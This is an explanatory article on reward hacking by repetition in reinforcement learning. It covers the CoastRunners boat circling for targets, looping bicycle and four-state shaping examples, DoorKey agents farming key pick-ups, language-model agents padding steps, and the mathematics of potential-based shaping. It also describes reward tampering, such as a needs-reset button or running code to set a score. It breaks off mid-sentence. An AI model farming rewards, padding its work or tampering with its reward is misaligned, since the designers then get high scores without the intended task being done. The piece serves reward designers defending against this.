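# Reward hacking by repetition: how agents farm intermediate rewards, and how to design and check a reward against it

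## Intermediate rewards and why agents repeat for them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Designers often add small rewards for partial progress, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long task gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Sometimes the agent can earn one of these small rewards repeatedly and collect more that way than by finishing the task. This is one form of reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward while failing to do what its designer wanted.

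### The boat in the lagoon

The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that the AI company OpenAI included in an internal benchmark for racing-game agents in 2016. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play CoastRunners think the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing, so they trained the agent on the score.

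The course has an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. The trained agent steered in a large circle there and timed its laps to reach the targets just as they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent above that of human players. It was also higher than any score a boat can reach by completing the course in the normal way. The circling therefore can't be put down to unfinished training, and there was no reason to expect that more training on the same score would produce a boat that races.

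Nine years later, Clark (2025) returned to the boat in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* and saw no difference between it and a language model trained on a reward that merely correlates with being helpful. In both cases, training optimizes a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, though Clark's comparison is a remark in a speech and doesn't prove anything about language models.

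A few terms make that structure easier to handle. A *state* is the full situation at one moment, which in CoastRunners includes the boat's position and speed and which targets are standing. An *action* is what the agent can do next, such as turning left. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; "follow the course to the finish" and "circle in the lagoon" are two policies. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to end. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in an episode:

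$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A late reward counts as much as an early one when $\gamma = 1$, but when $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

Training moves the policy towards a higher expected return, which is the return averaged over any chance in the game. The finish line therefore affects a CoastRunners agent only so far as it affects the score. In the lagoon, the agent can follow a *loop*, a sequence of actions that brings it back to a situation where it can earn the same reward again. If the targets had stayed down once hit, the agent could have collected their reward only once and would have had to leave the lagoon to earn more. Before any training,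 a designer can work out whether a given loop beats finishing from the reward it gives, how long it takes and how heavily the designer discounts later rewards.

### Why designers do not pay only at the finish

An obvious fix for CoastRunners is to give no reward for the targets and a single reward for crossing the finish line. This is a *task reward*, which measures what the designer wants achieved. It is also a *sparse reward*, which the agent receives rarely, often only at the end.

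*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) attributes the difficulty with sparse rewards to a lack of informative gradients, which indicate how to change the policy. In practice, the algorithm makes an action more likely when a better return follows it, so it needs returns that differ. An untrained boat steers almost at random. If none of its first thousand runs crosses the finish line, they all earn zero, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a run that got halfway round from one that hit the first wall.

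The same thing happens with language models. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) considered using GRPO to train language-model agents that call software tools over many steps. GRPO is a common training method that samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt in a group scores the same, the model learns nothing from that group. Chen and colleagues did not use task success as the reward, because it comes only once per episode. Even with a reward at every step for matching a known correct action, only 2.7 percent of the groups carried any information. Frequent rewards are therefore not enough; they also have to differ between better and worse behaviour that the agent actually produces.

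The usual response is to add *intermediate rewards*, which the agent can earn before it finishes the task. A reward with many of them is *dense*. An intermediate reward added to the task reward purely to make learning easier is a *shaping reward*. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) observe that many practical tasks rely heavily on rewarding the agent for reaching subgoals. Their subgoals are one-way, meaning that the agent can visit each only once per episode, unlike the targets in the lagoon.

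The benefit of intermediate rewards varies a good deal. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for an agent that has to bring a crystal into a target orientation. Both gave 100 for reaching the target. The dense version also rewarded each move according to its direction and size, while the sparse version subtracted 1 for every step. With the sparse version, the agent learned more slowly but ended at the same performance, presumably because it reached the target by chance often enough to learn without intermediate rewards.

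Intermediate rewards can decide whether an agent learns a task with several stages at all. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. The task reward is zero unless the agent reaches the goal. With that reward alone, 11 of 20 training runs learned to solve the task reliably. Metoyer then added a reward modelled on bodily needs. Three "needs" rise at every step, and the agent relieves them by seeing a new view, picking up an object, or opening or closing a door. The added reward is positive when the needs fall and negative when they rise. With slowly growing needs, all 20 runs solved the task. With needs that grew four times as fast, only 11 of 20 did, the same number as with the task reward alone. Metoyer also found that the needs themselves gave no exploration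 benefit after controlling for the built-in rewards for the key and the door, which suggests that the improvement came from rewarding the right subgoals.

### Reward hacking and farming

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early informal account of reward hacking, in which the designer's objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats its purpose. One of the paper's examples is a loop, although the paper does not call it that. A robot that earns a reward for cleaning up messes may make new messes in order to clean them.

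Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Take two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the designer actually uses, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

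In words, moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In CoastRunners, for example, if the true reward is for finishing the race and the proxy is the score, an agent that switches from racing to circling scores higher but doesn't finish the race.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot and three rooms that are equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, this reward and the true reward form an unhackable pair, because leaving out one of the three rooms can at worst turn a real difference into a tie. Rewarding it only for the attic can reverse the order. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while their true values are 1 and 2.

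A pair of rewards counts as hackable if a reversal is possible, whether or not any agent finds it. Skalse and colleagues defined it this way because learning algorithms often settle on mediocre policies and then improve suddenly, so a designer cannot count on an agent overlooking the bad policy. They prove that when the set of policies includes every policy that chooses actions by chance, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any reward that a designer would write is therefore hackable in this sense, but training on it does not always lead to hacking. In an earlier experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

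Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the earlier standard too restrictive and argue that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, their definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition is probably more useful to someone who has to approve a reward, because it covers whether optimising the proxy leaves the designer worse off than a known alternative. The definition of Skalse and colleagues is better for finding problems, because a reviewer can use it to look for two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. For repetition, the two to compare are clearly a policy that finishes the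 task and one that loops.

*Farming* is the special case of reward hacking in which an agent raises its return by repeating a rewarded local behaviour that does not advance the task. Repetition is not a problem in itself, since a warehouse robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers should keep delivering parcels. In DoorKey, however, an agent can leave the door locked and keep earning reward by dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need.

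An agent can farm rewards and still finish the task. Metoyer compared several kinds of route to the goal in 200 DoorKey layouts. At the fastest need growth, the highest-reward route among them in 199 of the layouts involved dropping the key and picking it up again once before going on to the goal. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent completes the task will miss this kind of repetition.

Farming also differs from *tampering*, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. The definition excludes gaming a reward function. In one of the paper's examples, a particular sequence of moves in some versions of Super Mario lets the player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. The boat didn't tamper with its reward, because it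 hit the targets and the game counted them correctly.

Metoyer put both exploits, farming and tampering, into the same grid world. Besides re-grabbing the key, the agent could in some runs press a button that reset its needs to zero, and so collect reward for relief it had not earned. The agent solved the task in 2 of 80 DoorKey runs with the button available and in 71 of 80 without it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a kind of reward hacking and call the border between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering wherever the state records its effects. They are right in theory, but a designer still has to prevent farming by changing what earns reward, and tampering by keeping the agent away from the machinery that computes the reward.

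Some agents repeat themselves even when it earns them no reward. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, reissue a tool call and get the same answer back. Changing the reward will not by itself explain or fix this.

### What the reward has to do

A reward must meet two requirements. An agent far from competent must still get different returns for better and worse attempts, so that it can learn, and no policy that repeats a loop should earn more than one that completes the task. A reward given only at the finish line meets the second requirement but may fail the first. The agent learned very effectively from the CoastRunners score, but that score failed the second requirement. These requirements conflict because a practised agent might collect twice each intermediate reward that guides a beginner.

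The problem remains, in a different form, when people or a learned model define the reward. In 2016 OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate episodes, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. It also warned that a reward inferred from other games could extrapolate wrongly and assign high values to behaviour that matches no reasonable goal.

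An agent can keep farming an intermediate reward even when the reward function ranks reaching the goal above farming. Metoyer examined nine training runs in which DoorKey agents had learned to farm the key under fast-growing needs. Each pick-up relieved one need while the other two climbed to their maximum, and the agents' mean discounted return was −0.936. In each of the 200 layouts, some route to the goal earned at least 0.966. The comparison slightly favors these routes, because Metoyer computed them from the whole layout while the agents saw only a small window around themselves, but the gap is still wide. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that an agent that finds an easy source of reward will not be inclined to stop. A policy that spends its episodes dropping and re-grabbing a key seldom reaches the goal, so the algorithm gets little of the experience it needs to learn how much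 more reward the goal brings.

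## Working out when a loop pays

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Half of each circle brought it closer to the goal and earned reward, and the other half brought no penalty. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained and the goal is far away, a circle of any size earns about a third (1/π) as much per metre as riding straight at the goal, but the agent can keep circling and earning reward indefinitely, while the straight ride ends at the goal.

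Later accounts often change the details. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases where an agent met its objective as written but not as intended, the bicycle circles the goal. Parr (2024), in a set of lecture slides called *Shaping*, describes a reward for balancing that adds up until it outweighs the goal. Parr's version would need a different fix, because the agent earns reward for every moment it stays upright, without having to ride over the same ground again.

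### A bicycle with four positions

Klassen's slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to four states in a row, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. They present the 1999 paper of the same title by Ng, Harada and Russell, which traces well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that do not come from a potential (a number assigned to each state).

Every step earns −1, except the last step into the goal, which earns 100. To guide the agent toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each rightward step that doesn't reach it. Each of those steps now earns −1 + 3 = 2, while a step left still earns −1. An agent that steps right and then left returns to where it started with a net gain of 1 point.

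Without discounting, an agent that starts at the far left and rides straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. If it goes back and forth once on the way, it earns 107, and if it does so a thousand times, it earns 1,106. Each extra lap adds 1 point, so no policy that ever finishes is optimal. Before the designer added the bonus, each lap lost 2 points, so a bonus of exactly 2 would have made a lap break even. The bonus causes the whole problem, even though it looks tiny next to the 100 points at the goal.

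### What discounting changes

Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry, since every lap delays the goal. Let $V$ be the return from heading for the goal now, $k$ the number of steps in one lap, and $L$ the discounted reward from that lap. Going round once and then finishing earns $L + \gamma^k V$, so a lap pays when

$$L > (1-\gamma^k)\,V, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{L}{1-\gamma^k} > V.$$

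The right-hand side of the first inequality is the return lost by reaching the goal $k$ steps later. The left-hand side of the second is the return from looping forever. The two inequalities are the same condition, so there is no case in which a few laps increase the return but further laps reduce it. After one beneficial lap, the agent is in the same state with the same choice, so another lap is just as beneficial.

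From the state beside the goal, the bicycle can finish at once for a reward of 100, or step left (−1) and then right (+2), which returns it to the same state. With discount factor $\gamma$, each loop earns $2\gamma - 1$ and takes two steps, so looping forever is worth $(2\gamma-1)/(1-\gamma^2)$.

| γ | One lap earns | Delaying the goal costs | Looping forever is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
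| 0.9 | 0.80 | 19.00 | 4.2 | finish (100) |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.99 | 49.2 | finish (100) |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.20 | 499.2 | loop |

Looping becomes the better choice at a γ of about 0.995. When γ is close to 1, a loop's total discounted reward is roughly its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The bicycle averages half a point per step, so at γ = 0.99 its loop is worth roughly 50 points.

At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth twice as much as looping, which is a small margin. Raising the bonus from 3 to a little over 4 would make looping the better choice. Looping is also better if the attempt at the goal succeeds less than 49 percent of the time and a failure ends the episode with nothing. Parr makes a similar point about the bicycle, which may keep circling if turning towards the goal is risky. An agent fails often early in training, so looping may be the better choice until it becomes competent.

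Lowering γ reduces the value of a distant goal as well as the value of the loop, and it often reduces the goal's value faster. Suppose the same loop lies some way from the goal and the steps between them earn nothing. At γ = 0.99, the goal is worth more than the loop up to a distance of about 70 steps, but at γ = 0.9 only up to about 30. A designer who lowers γ to stop a loop near the goal could therefore make a loop near the start worth more than completing the task.

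Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, did this kind of calculation for imitation learning. In the method they examined, a classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns more the better it passes for the expert. A common form of this reward is never negative. Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while the agent goes back to the first state once before finishing. The step back earns about zero, because the expert never takes it, but it lets the agent earn the reward for the opening step again. Write $r_{12}$ for that reward and $r_{2g}$ for the reward for the step into the goal. The direct route is better only if

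$$r_{12} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_{2g}.$$

At γ = 0.99, which Kostrikov and colleagues call a standard value, the agent therefore prefers the expert's route only if the reward for the opening step is less than about 2 percent of the reward for the final step. With a fully trained classifier, the two rewards are about 0.3 and 0.477. The first is 63 percent of the second, far above that limit, so the agent earns more by taking the detour. With these rewards, γ would have to be below about 0.73 for the agent to prefer the expert's route, and few designers would accept so low a value except on very short tasks.

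### What a time limit changes

Training code usually cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, which prevents endless loops but not farming. If the bicycle has 201 steps, starts beside the goal and its rewards are not discounted, finishing at once earns 100 and looping until time runs out earns 99. The best policy loops 100 times and rides into the goal on the last step, for a return of 200. It succeeds in every episode, as would a policy that goes straight to the goal, so the success rate does not reveal the 200 wasted steps. With discounting, the lap-by-lap comparison still applies while there is time for another lap. At γ = 0.99 the bicycle finishes immediately, and at γ = 0.999 it keeps looping and finishes at the end.

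*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) isolates this behaviour in the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then receive a reward of −1 on every further step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the final step. In a simulated hopping task, an agent that could observe the remaining time learned similar timing. It hopped forward, then threw itself ahead as time ran out to gain a little more distance.

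An agent that cannot tell how much time remains cannot loop until just before the limit and then finish. In the four-state bicycle example, an agent that always acts the same way in the same state must either finish at once for 100 points or loop to the limit for half a point per step. Looping earns more once episodes are longer than about 200 steps, and the success rate then falls to zero, which makes the problem obvious. (A policy that finishes with a small probability on each pass gives results between these two.) Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent a clock for tasks with a real time limit, but the clock can let the agent loop first and still finish, so that the success rate no longer reveals the problem.

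The designer also has to know how the training code treats the time limit. If the code treats it as a real end to the episode, the finite calculation applies. Some code instead adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards, which makes sense when the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience. The agent then learns as though the episode continued, so the right value for a loop is what it would earn if repeated forever. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopping agent this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. An agent that had learned to farm a reward would have the same incentive to continue.

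### What makes the reward available again

To use the inequality, a designer needs the reward earned on each lap and the lap's length. Where to find these values depends on what lets the agent earn the same reward again.

The bicycle agent earns its bonus again by returning to an earlier position, so whether the loop pays depends on the total reward for the whole lap, including the way back. In a video pinball game on the list of specification gaming examples, the agent nudged the table so that the ball kept passing back and forth over a high-scoring switch, earning points in both directions.

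Agents can also farm rewards for being near a goal. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), agents could earn early rewards within 200 metres of the goal, rising to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where the agent counted as having arrived. A place 150 metres away gave half the goal reward, so two visits to it would have matched the goal reward if repeat visits had counted. To prevent this kind of farming, the designers rewarded each place only once, and only while the agent was getting closer to the goal. A longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one, because it could pass through more rewarded places.

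**Doing and undoing.** The agent reverses its own work in order to do it again, like the cleaning robot that makes new messes. Each lap earns the reward for doing the work minus whatever reward the agent loses by undoing it, and designers easily forget to penalize the undoing. In one set of DoorKey runs, Metoyer gave a fixed bonus each time an event such as picking up the key occurred. All 20 agents farmed the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. Since the agent has to drop the key before it can pick it up again, a 640-step episode has room for about 320 pick-ups, so these agents did almost nothing else. They collected about 77 in bonuses per episode, while the task reward can never exceed 1.

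If the reward recovers gradually, as it does with Metoyer's growing needs, the gain from a loop depends mainly on how much the reward recovers during one lap. When growth is slow, a need that the agent relieved two steps ago has hardly grown back. None of 20 agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

A repeated action does not prove that an agent is farming reward. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) shows a language-model agent that had to find two spray bottles and put them in a toilet. It put one there, then took the same bottle out and put it back three times, and failed when it reached 50 steps. An agent trained with the paper's method finished the task in 15. The example doesn't indicate that the cycle earned any reward, and the first agent may have lost track of which bottle it had already moved. Adding up the reward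 over one cycle would show whether the agent gained any by repeating it.

**An agent can wait for a rewarded object to reappear**, as with the targets in CoastRunners. In the Atari game Elevator Action, according to the same list, an agent stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small reward. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge exploited a flaw in the emulator to make a key reappear, although that may have been an intended feature of the game.

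Whether a loop is worthwhile for the agent depends on the size of the reward and the time between appearances. Suppose an object gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Collecting it forever has a discounted return of about 204 if it reappears every 5 steps, and about 25 if it reappears every 50. Making the object reappear more slowly can therefore work as well as cutting the reward, provided the agent can't collect something else while it waits, as the boat could.

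A loop can also prolong the episode it runs in. An evolutionary algorithm playing Q*bert learned to lure an opponent off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and then used that life to repeat the trick. A designer who had estimated the loop's total reward from the starting number of lives would have got a figure that was far too low.

**Staying in a rewarded state.** Parr's slides describe a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for reaching the ball as well as for scoring. It "vibrated" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tried to score. The list of specification gaming examples credits the case to Ng and colleagues. At γ = 0.99, a robot that could touch the ball at every step would collect 100 times the reward for one touch. If a goal ends the episode, it must be worth more than 100 touches, and considerably more if most shots miss.

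Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, compared the rewards for kicking and scoring over a whole game. They evolved simulated soccer teams and gave them credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it, so that teams could improve before they had learned to score. Each goal earned a full point, and they scaled the credit for kicking so that a whole game's worth came to less than a hundredth of a point and could never outweigh a goal.

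The simplest reward for staying in an episode is a small bonus for every step survived. In one of Pardo and colleagues' control tasks, an agent trained without discounting and without a clock learned to stand still and collect this bonus. Whether an agent prefers to stay depends on how the reward per step, multiplied by the number of steps it can expect, compares with the reward for ending the episode, which is often zero by default. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses this to explain two opposite failures: an agent rewarded at every step avoids finishing a task that ends when it succeeds, while one penalized at every step hurries to end an episode it was supposed to survive. A designer who adds a per-step penalty to break up a loop should check that failing quickly doesn't now give the agent the highest total reward.

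**Padding with extra steps.** Where each step earns its own score, an agent can raise its total by adding steps, even if it never returns to an earlier situation. Some language models do this by padding their reasoning. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains agents that run shell commands, penalises steps that contain only reasoning, commands that only wait, and the third identical command in a row, because agents could otherwise inflate their step count. In *VAGEN* (2025), agents repeated sentences that had earned a high reward, even in states where the sentences did not fit.

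Whether padding raises the overall score depends on how the designer combines the step scores. If the designer sums them, a filler step helps whenever its reward minus any penalty is above zero, so ten fillers that each add 0.5 raise the total by 5 points. If the designer averages them, a filler helps only when it scores above the average of the existing steps. This makes padding harder, but an agent can still dilute one bad step with many easy ones.

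### Loops that agents learn although they do not pay

These calculations identify the policy that earns the most, but training doesn't always find it, as the DoorKey agents with fast-growing needs showed. Metoyer tested how well such a calculation predicts farming and found that it did poorly. Before the runs, the study combined the need growth, the discount factor and the weight on the needs reward into one index of how tempting the key loop was, and used it to make predictions. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 was predicted to cut the number of farming agents to at most 2 in 10, but it stayed at 7 in 10. Slower need growth with a larger weight, set to keep the index the same, was predicted to produce about as much farming, but no agent farmed. Only the prediction about changing need growth alone was correct.

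Failing to find the goal early in training is probably not the main reason these agents farmed. Metoyer also tested agents that started in the goal room early in training, and 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without that head start.

Rescaling the learning signal had a much larger effect. Many training algorithms rescale this signal to a standard size in each batch, so even small differences in reward change the policy substantially. With needs growing at 1/40 per step, 27 of 60 agents farmed with rescaling on and none of 60 with it off. The task mattered too. In KeyCorridor, a related grid world that the agents learned quickly, they went through a phase of repeated pick-ups, with a median peak of 28 per episode at the fastest need growth, but almost all of them later stopped. One agent in 80 still averaged about five pick-ups per episode at the end of training while solving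 the task.

Unlike these needs-based loops, the fixed bonus for picking up the key gave far more reward than finishing, and agents farmed it even with the rescaling off. A designer who finds that a loop gives more reward than finishing should expect an agent to discover it eventually. Finding that it doesn't is weaker evidence about what agents will do, because settings unrelated to the reward can affect whether they farm it anyway.

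## Making the reward cancel around a loop

The four-state bicycle gained points by going back and forth because its designer paid 3 points for a step right and charged nothing for a step left. Charging 3 points for the step left would close that loop. In a larger task, though, an agent can get back to where it started by thousands of routes, and a designer can't price them one at a time. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell solved this by attaching the numbers to states instead of moves. The designer gives every state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and the agent earns the change in potential on top of the task reward:

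$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor it learns with. A reward of this form is called *potential-based shaping*.

Klassen gives the bicycle's four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, gives the goal a potential of 9 too, and uses no discounting. A step right still earns −1 + 3 = 2. A step left now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a lap back and forth loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any guidance. Riding straight from the far left to the goal earns 106, as it did with the bonus, but one extra lap lowers the total to 104, and a thousand laps lower it to −1,894.

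Without discounting, the changes in potential along any path that ends where it began add up to zero, just as a walker who returns to the car has climbed as far as they have descended.

### Why every policy shifts by the same amount

Take a run that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and ends in $s_3$. Its shaping rewards, each discounted for the step at which the agent receives it, are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big).$$

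Multiplying out gives $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step and $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, which cancel. The two terms in $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel in the same way. Only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes this out for a run of any length $N$. If $G$ is the original return, the shaped return is

$$G_\Phi = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

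The agent cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because it has not acted yet. The end term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ is zero if the designer gives the final state a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, the term approaches zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The shaped return of every run from $s_0$ is therefore its original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Since this holds for every run, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. This result is called *policy invariance*, and it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

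Klassen's slides derive the same result from the values of single actions. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. The difference $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ satisfies the equation that defines action values in the shaped problem, so it is the shaped action value. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in $s$, and the best action doesn't change.

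The proof also covers laps under discounting, where the shaping rewards do not add up to exactly zero. A lap of $k$ steps that starts and ends in $s$ collects $-(1-\gamma^k)\Phi(s)$ in shaping, which is a gain when the potential is negative. But shaping also changes the return from heading for the goal from $V$ to $V - \Phi(s)$. A lap with reward $L$ paid when $L > (1-\gamma^k)V$. With shaping the condition becomes

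$$L - (1-\gamma^k)\Phi(s) > (1-\gamma^k)\big(V - \Phi(s)\big),$$

and the potential drops out. A lap pays with shaping exactly when it paid without. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the related point that people sometimes claim too much here, namely that a cycle produces no shaping reward. Single steps around a cycle can earn a good deal. The agent just can't use the cycle to raise its return above what the task reward already allowed.

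Potential-based shaping therefore will not fix a task reward that already has a profitable loop. Adding a potential to the CoastRunners score would still have left circling in the lagoon as the better policy. The designer would have to replace the score with a reward for finishing before using a potential to guide the boat along the course.

Wiewiora proved a result in 2003 that helps explain why a bad potential does so little lasting harm. As Bahrpeyma restates it, if a learner keeps a table with one value per action in each state, adding shaping from a fixed potential $\Phi$ changes its updates in the same way as filling the table with $\Phi$ at the start instead of zeros. A wrong potential is therefore a wrong first guess, which the learner corrects with experience. The equivalence requires a learner that chooses actions by the differences between their values, and Bahrpeyma cautions against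 assuming it holds for neural networks.

### What the necessity result claims

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, adding a potential difference is the only change to a reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other added reward may make a bad policy optimal, though it doesn't always.

Suppose the designer of the bicycle task gives a bonus of 1 for each step right and subtracts nothing for a step left. This bonus is not a potential difference, but if every step also carries a penalty of 1, a lap of one step right and one step left earns 1 − 2 = −1, and riding straight to the goal remains the best policy. If someone later reduces the penalty to 0.4, the same lap earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the agent can farm it. A potential difference would have been safe with either penalty.

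*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes which other reward changes are safe once the environment is known. Suppose an action leads to the left room or the right room with equal chance. A designer can add 5 to the reward for landing in the left room and subtract 5 for the right, and no policy gains or loses on average. If the odds change to 60:40 in favor of the left room, the action gains an average of 1 point per attempt, and an agent can farm that gain by repeating it. The paper also describes a much wider class of safe changes, which can reshape rewards almost freely as long as the optimal actions in each state stay optimal. To use that class, the designer must already know the optimal actions, and few designers who need a shaping reward know them.

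So a bonus that isn't a potential difference can still be safe, but its safety depends on facts about the environment. A reviewer has to identify those facts and check whether they will still hold after someone changes the level, the robot or the step penalty.

### The end of the episode

The cancellation leaves one term that the agent can influence, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, because the agent's actions decide where and when the run ends. Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, reaching the first goal gives a shaped reward of $100 + 10\gamma$, and reaching the second gives $1000\gamma$. The agent therefore prefers the second goal whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every value in use.

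The remedy is to treat the potential as zero wherever a run ends. The shaping reward on the last step is then $-\Phi(s)$, which cancels the potential the agent had built up. In the bicycle example, the reward for the step into the goal would be 100 − 9 = 91, and the total for the straight ride would be 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but shows in the 2017 paper that this fails. The agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end, so the potentials of the states leading to two goals can still affect which goal it prefers.

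A goal potential of 9 was harmless in Klassen's version because there was one goal and no discounting, so every finished run included the same 9 points. With discounting, even a single goal must have a potential of zero, since $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on how long the agent takes to get there.

Distance-based potentials are often negative, and this produces a reward that looks like an obvious bug. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent stands one step from a goal worth 1, in a state with $\Phi = -10$. If it stays where it is, it earns

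$$0.99 \times (-10) - (-10) = +0.1$$

on every step, for doing nothing. Staying forever is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10. But stepping into the goal, whose potential is zero, pays 0 − (−10) = 10 at once. The agent collects a total of 10 in shaping whatever it does, and the task reward decides between the policies. If the code leaves out the shaping reward on the last step, that balance is gone.

| Behaviour | Return with the end at zero | Return with no shaping on the last step |
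|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 11.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait 100 steps, then finish | 10.37 | 6.71 |
| Wait forever | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Finishing sooner is better, as it should be, when the terminal state's potential is zero, but if the last shaping reward is missing, the best policy is never to finish. A reviewer who sees an agent earn +0.1 for standing still should therefore check how the code handles the end of an episode before changing the potential.

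A time limit also counts as an end. Grześ points out that when a run is cut off after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the state the agent is in has to be zero for that run. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. In the undiscounted bicycle example, if time runs out when the bicycle is beside the goal and the code leaves the potential there at 9, the agent keeps 9 points that it would have lost by finishing.

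This rule assumes that the training code treats the cut-off as a real end. If the code instead adds an estimate of later rewards, the potential has to keep its ordinary value. That estimate includes the shaping rewards, so it already contains $-\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the end term. Setting the potential to zero as well would bring the error back.

### Discounts, moving potentials and stored rewards

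The $\gamma$ in the shaping reward has to be the one the agent learns with, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, spell out. A designer who writes $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and forgets the discount has in effect added an extra reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ for every state the agent enters, because

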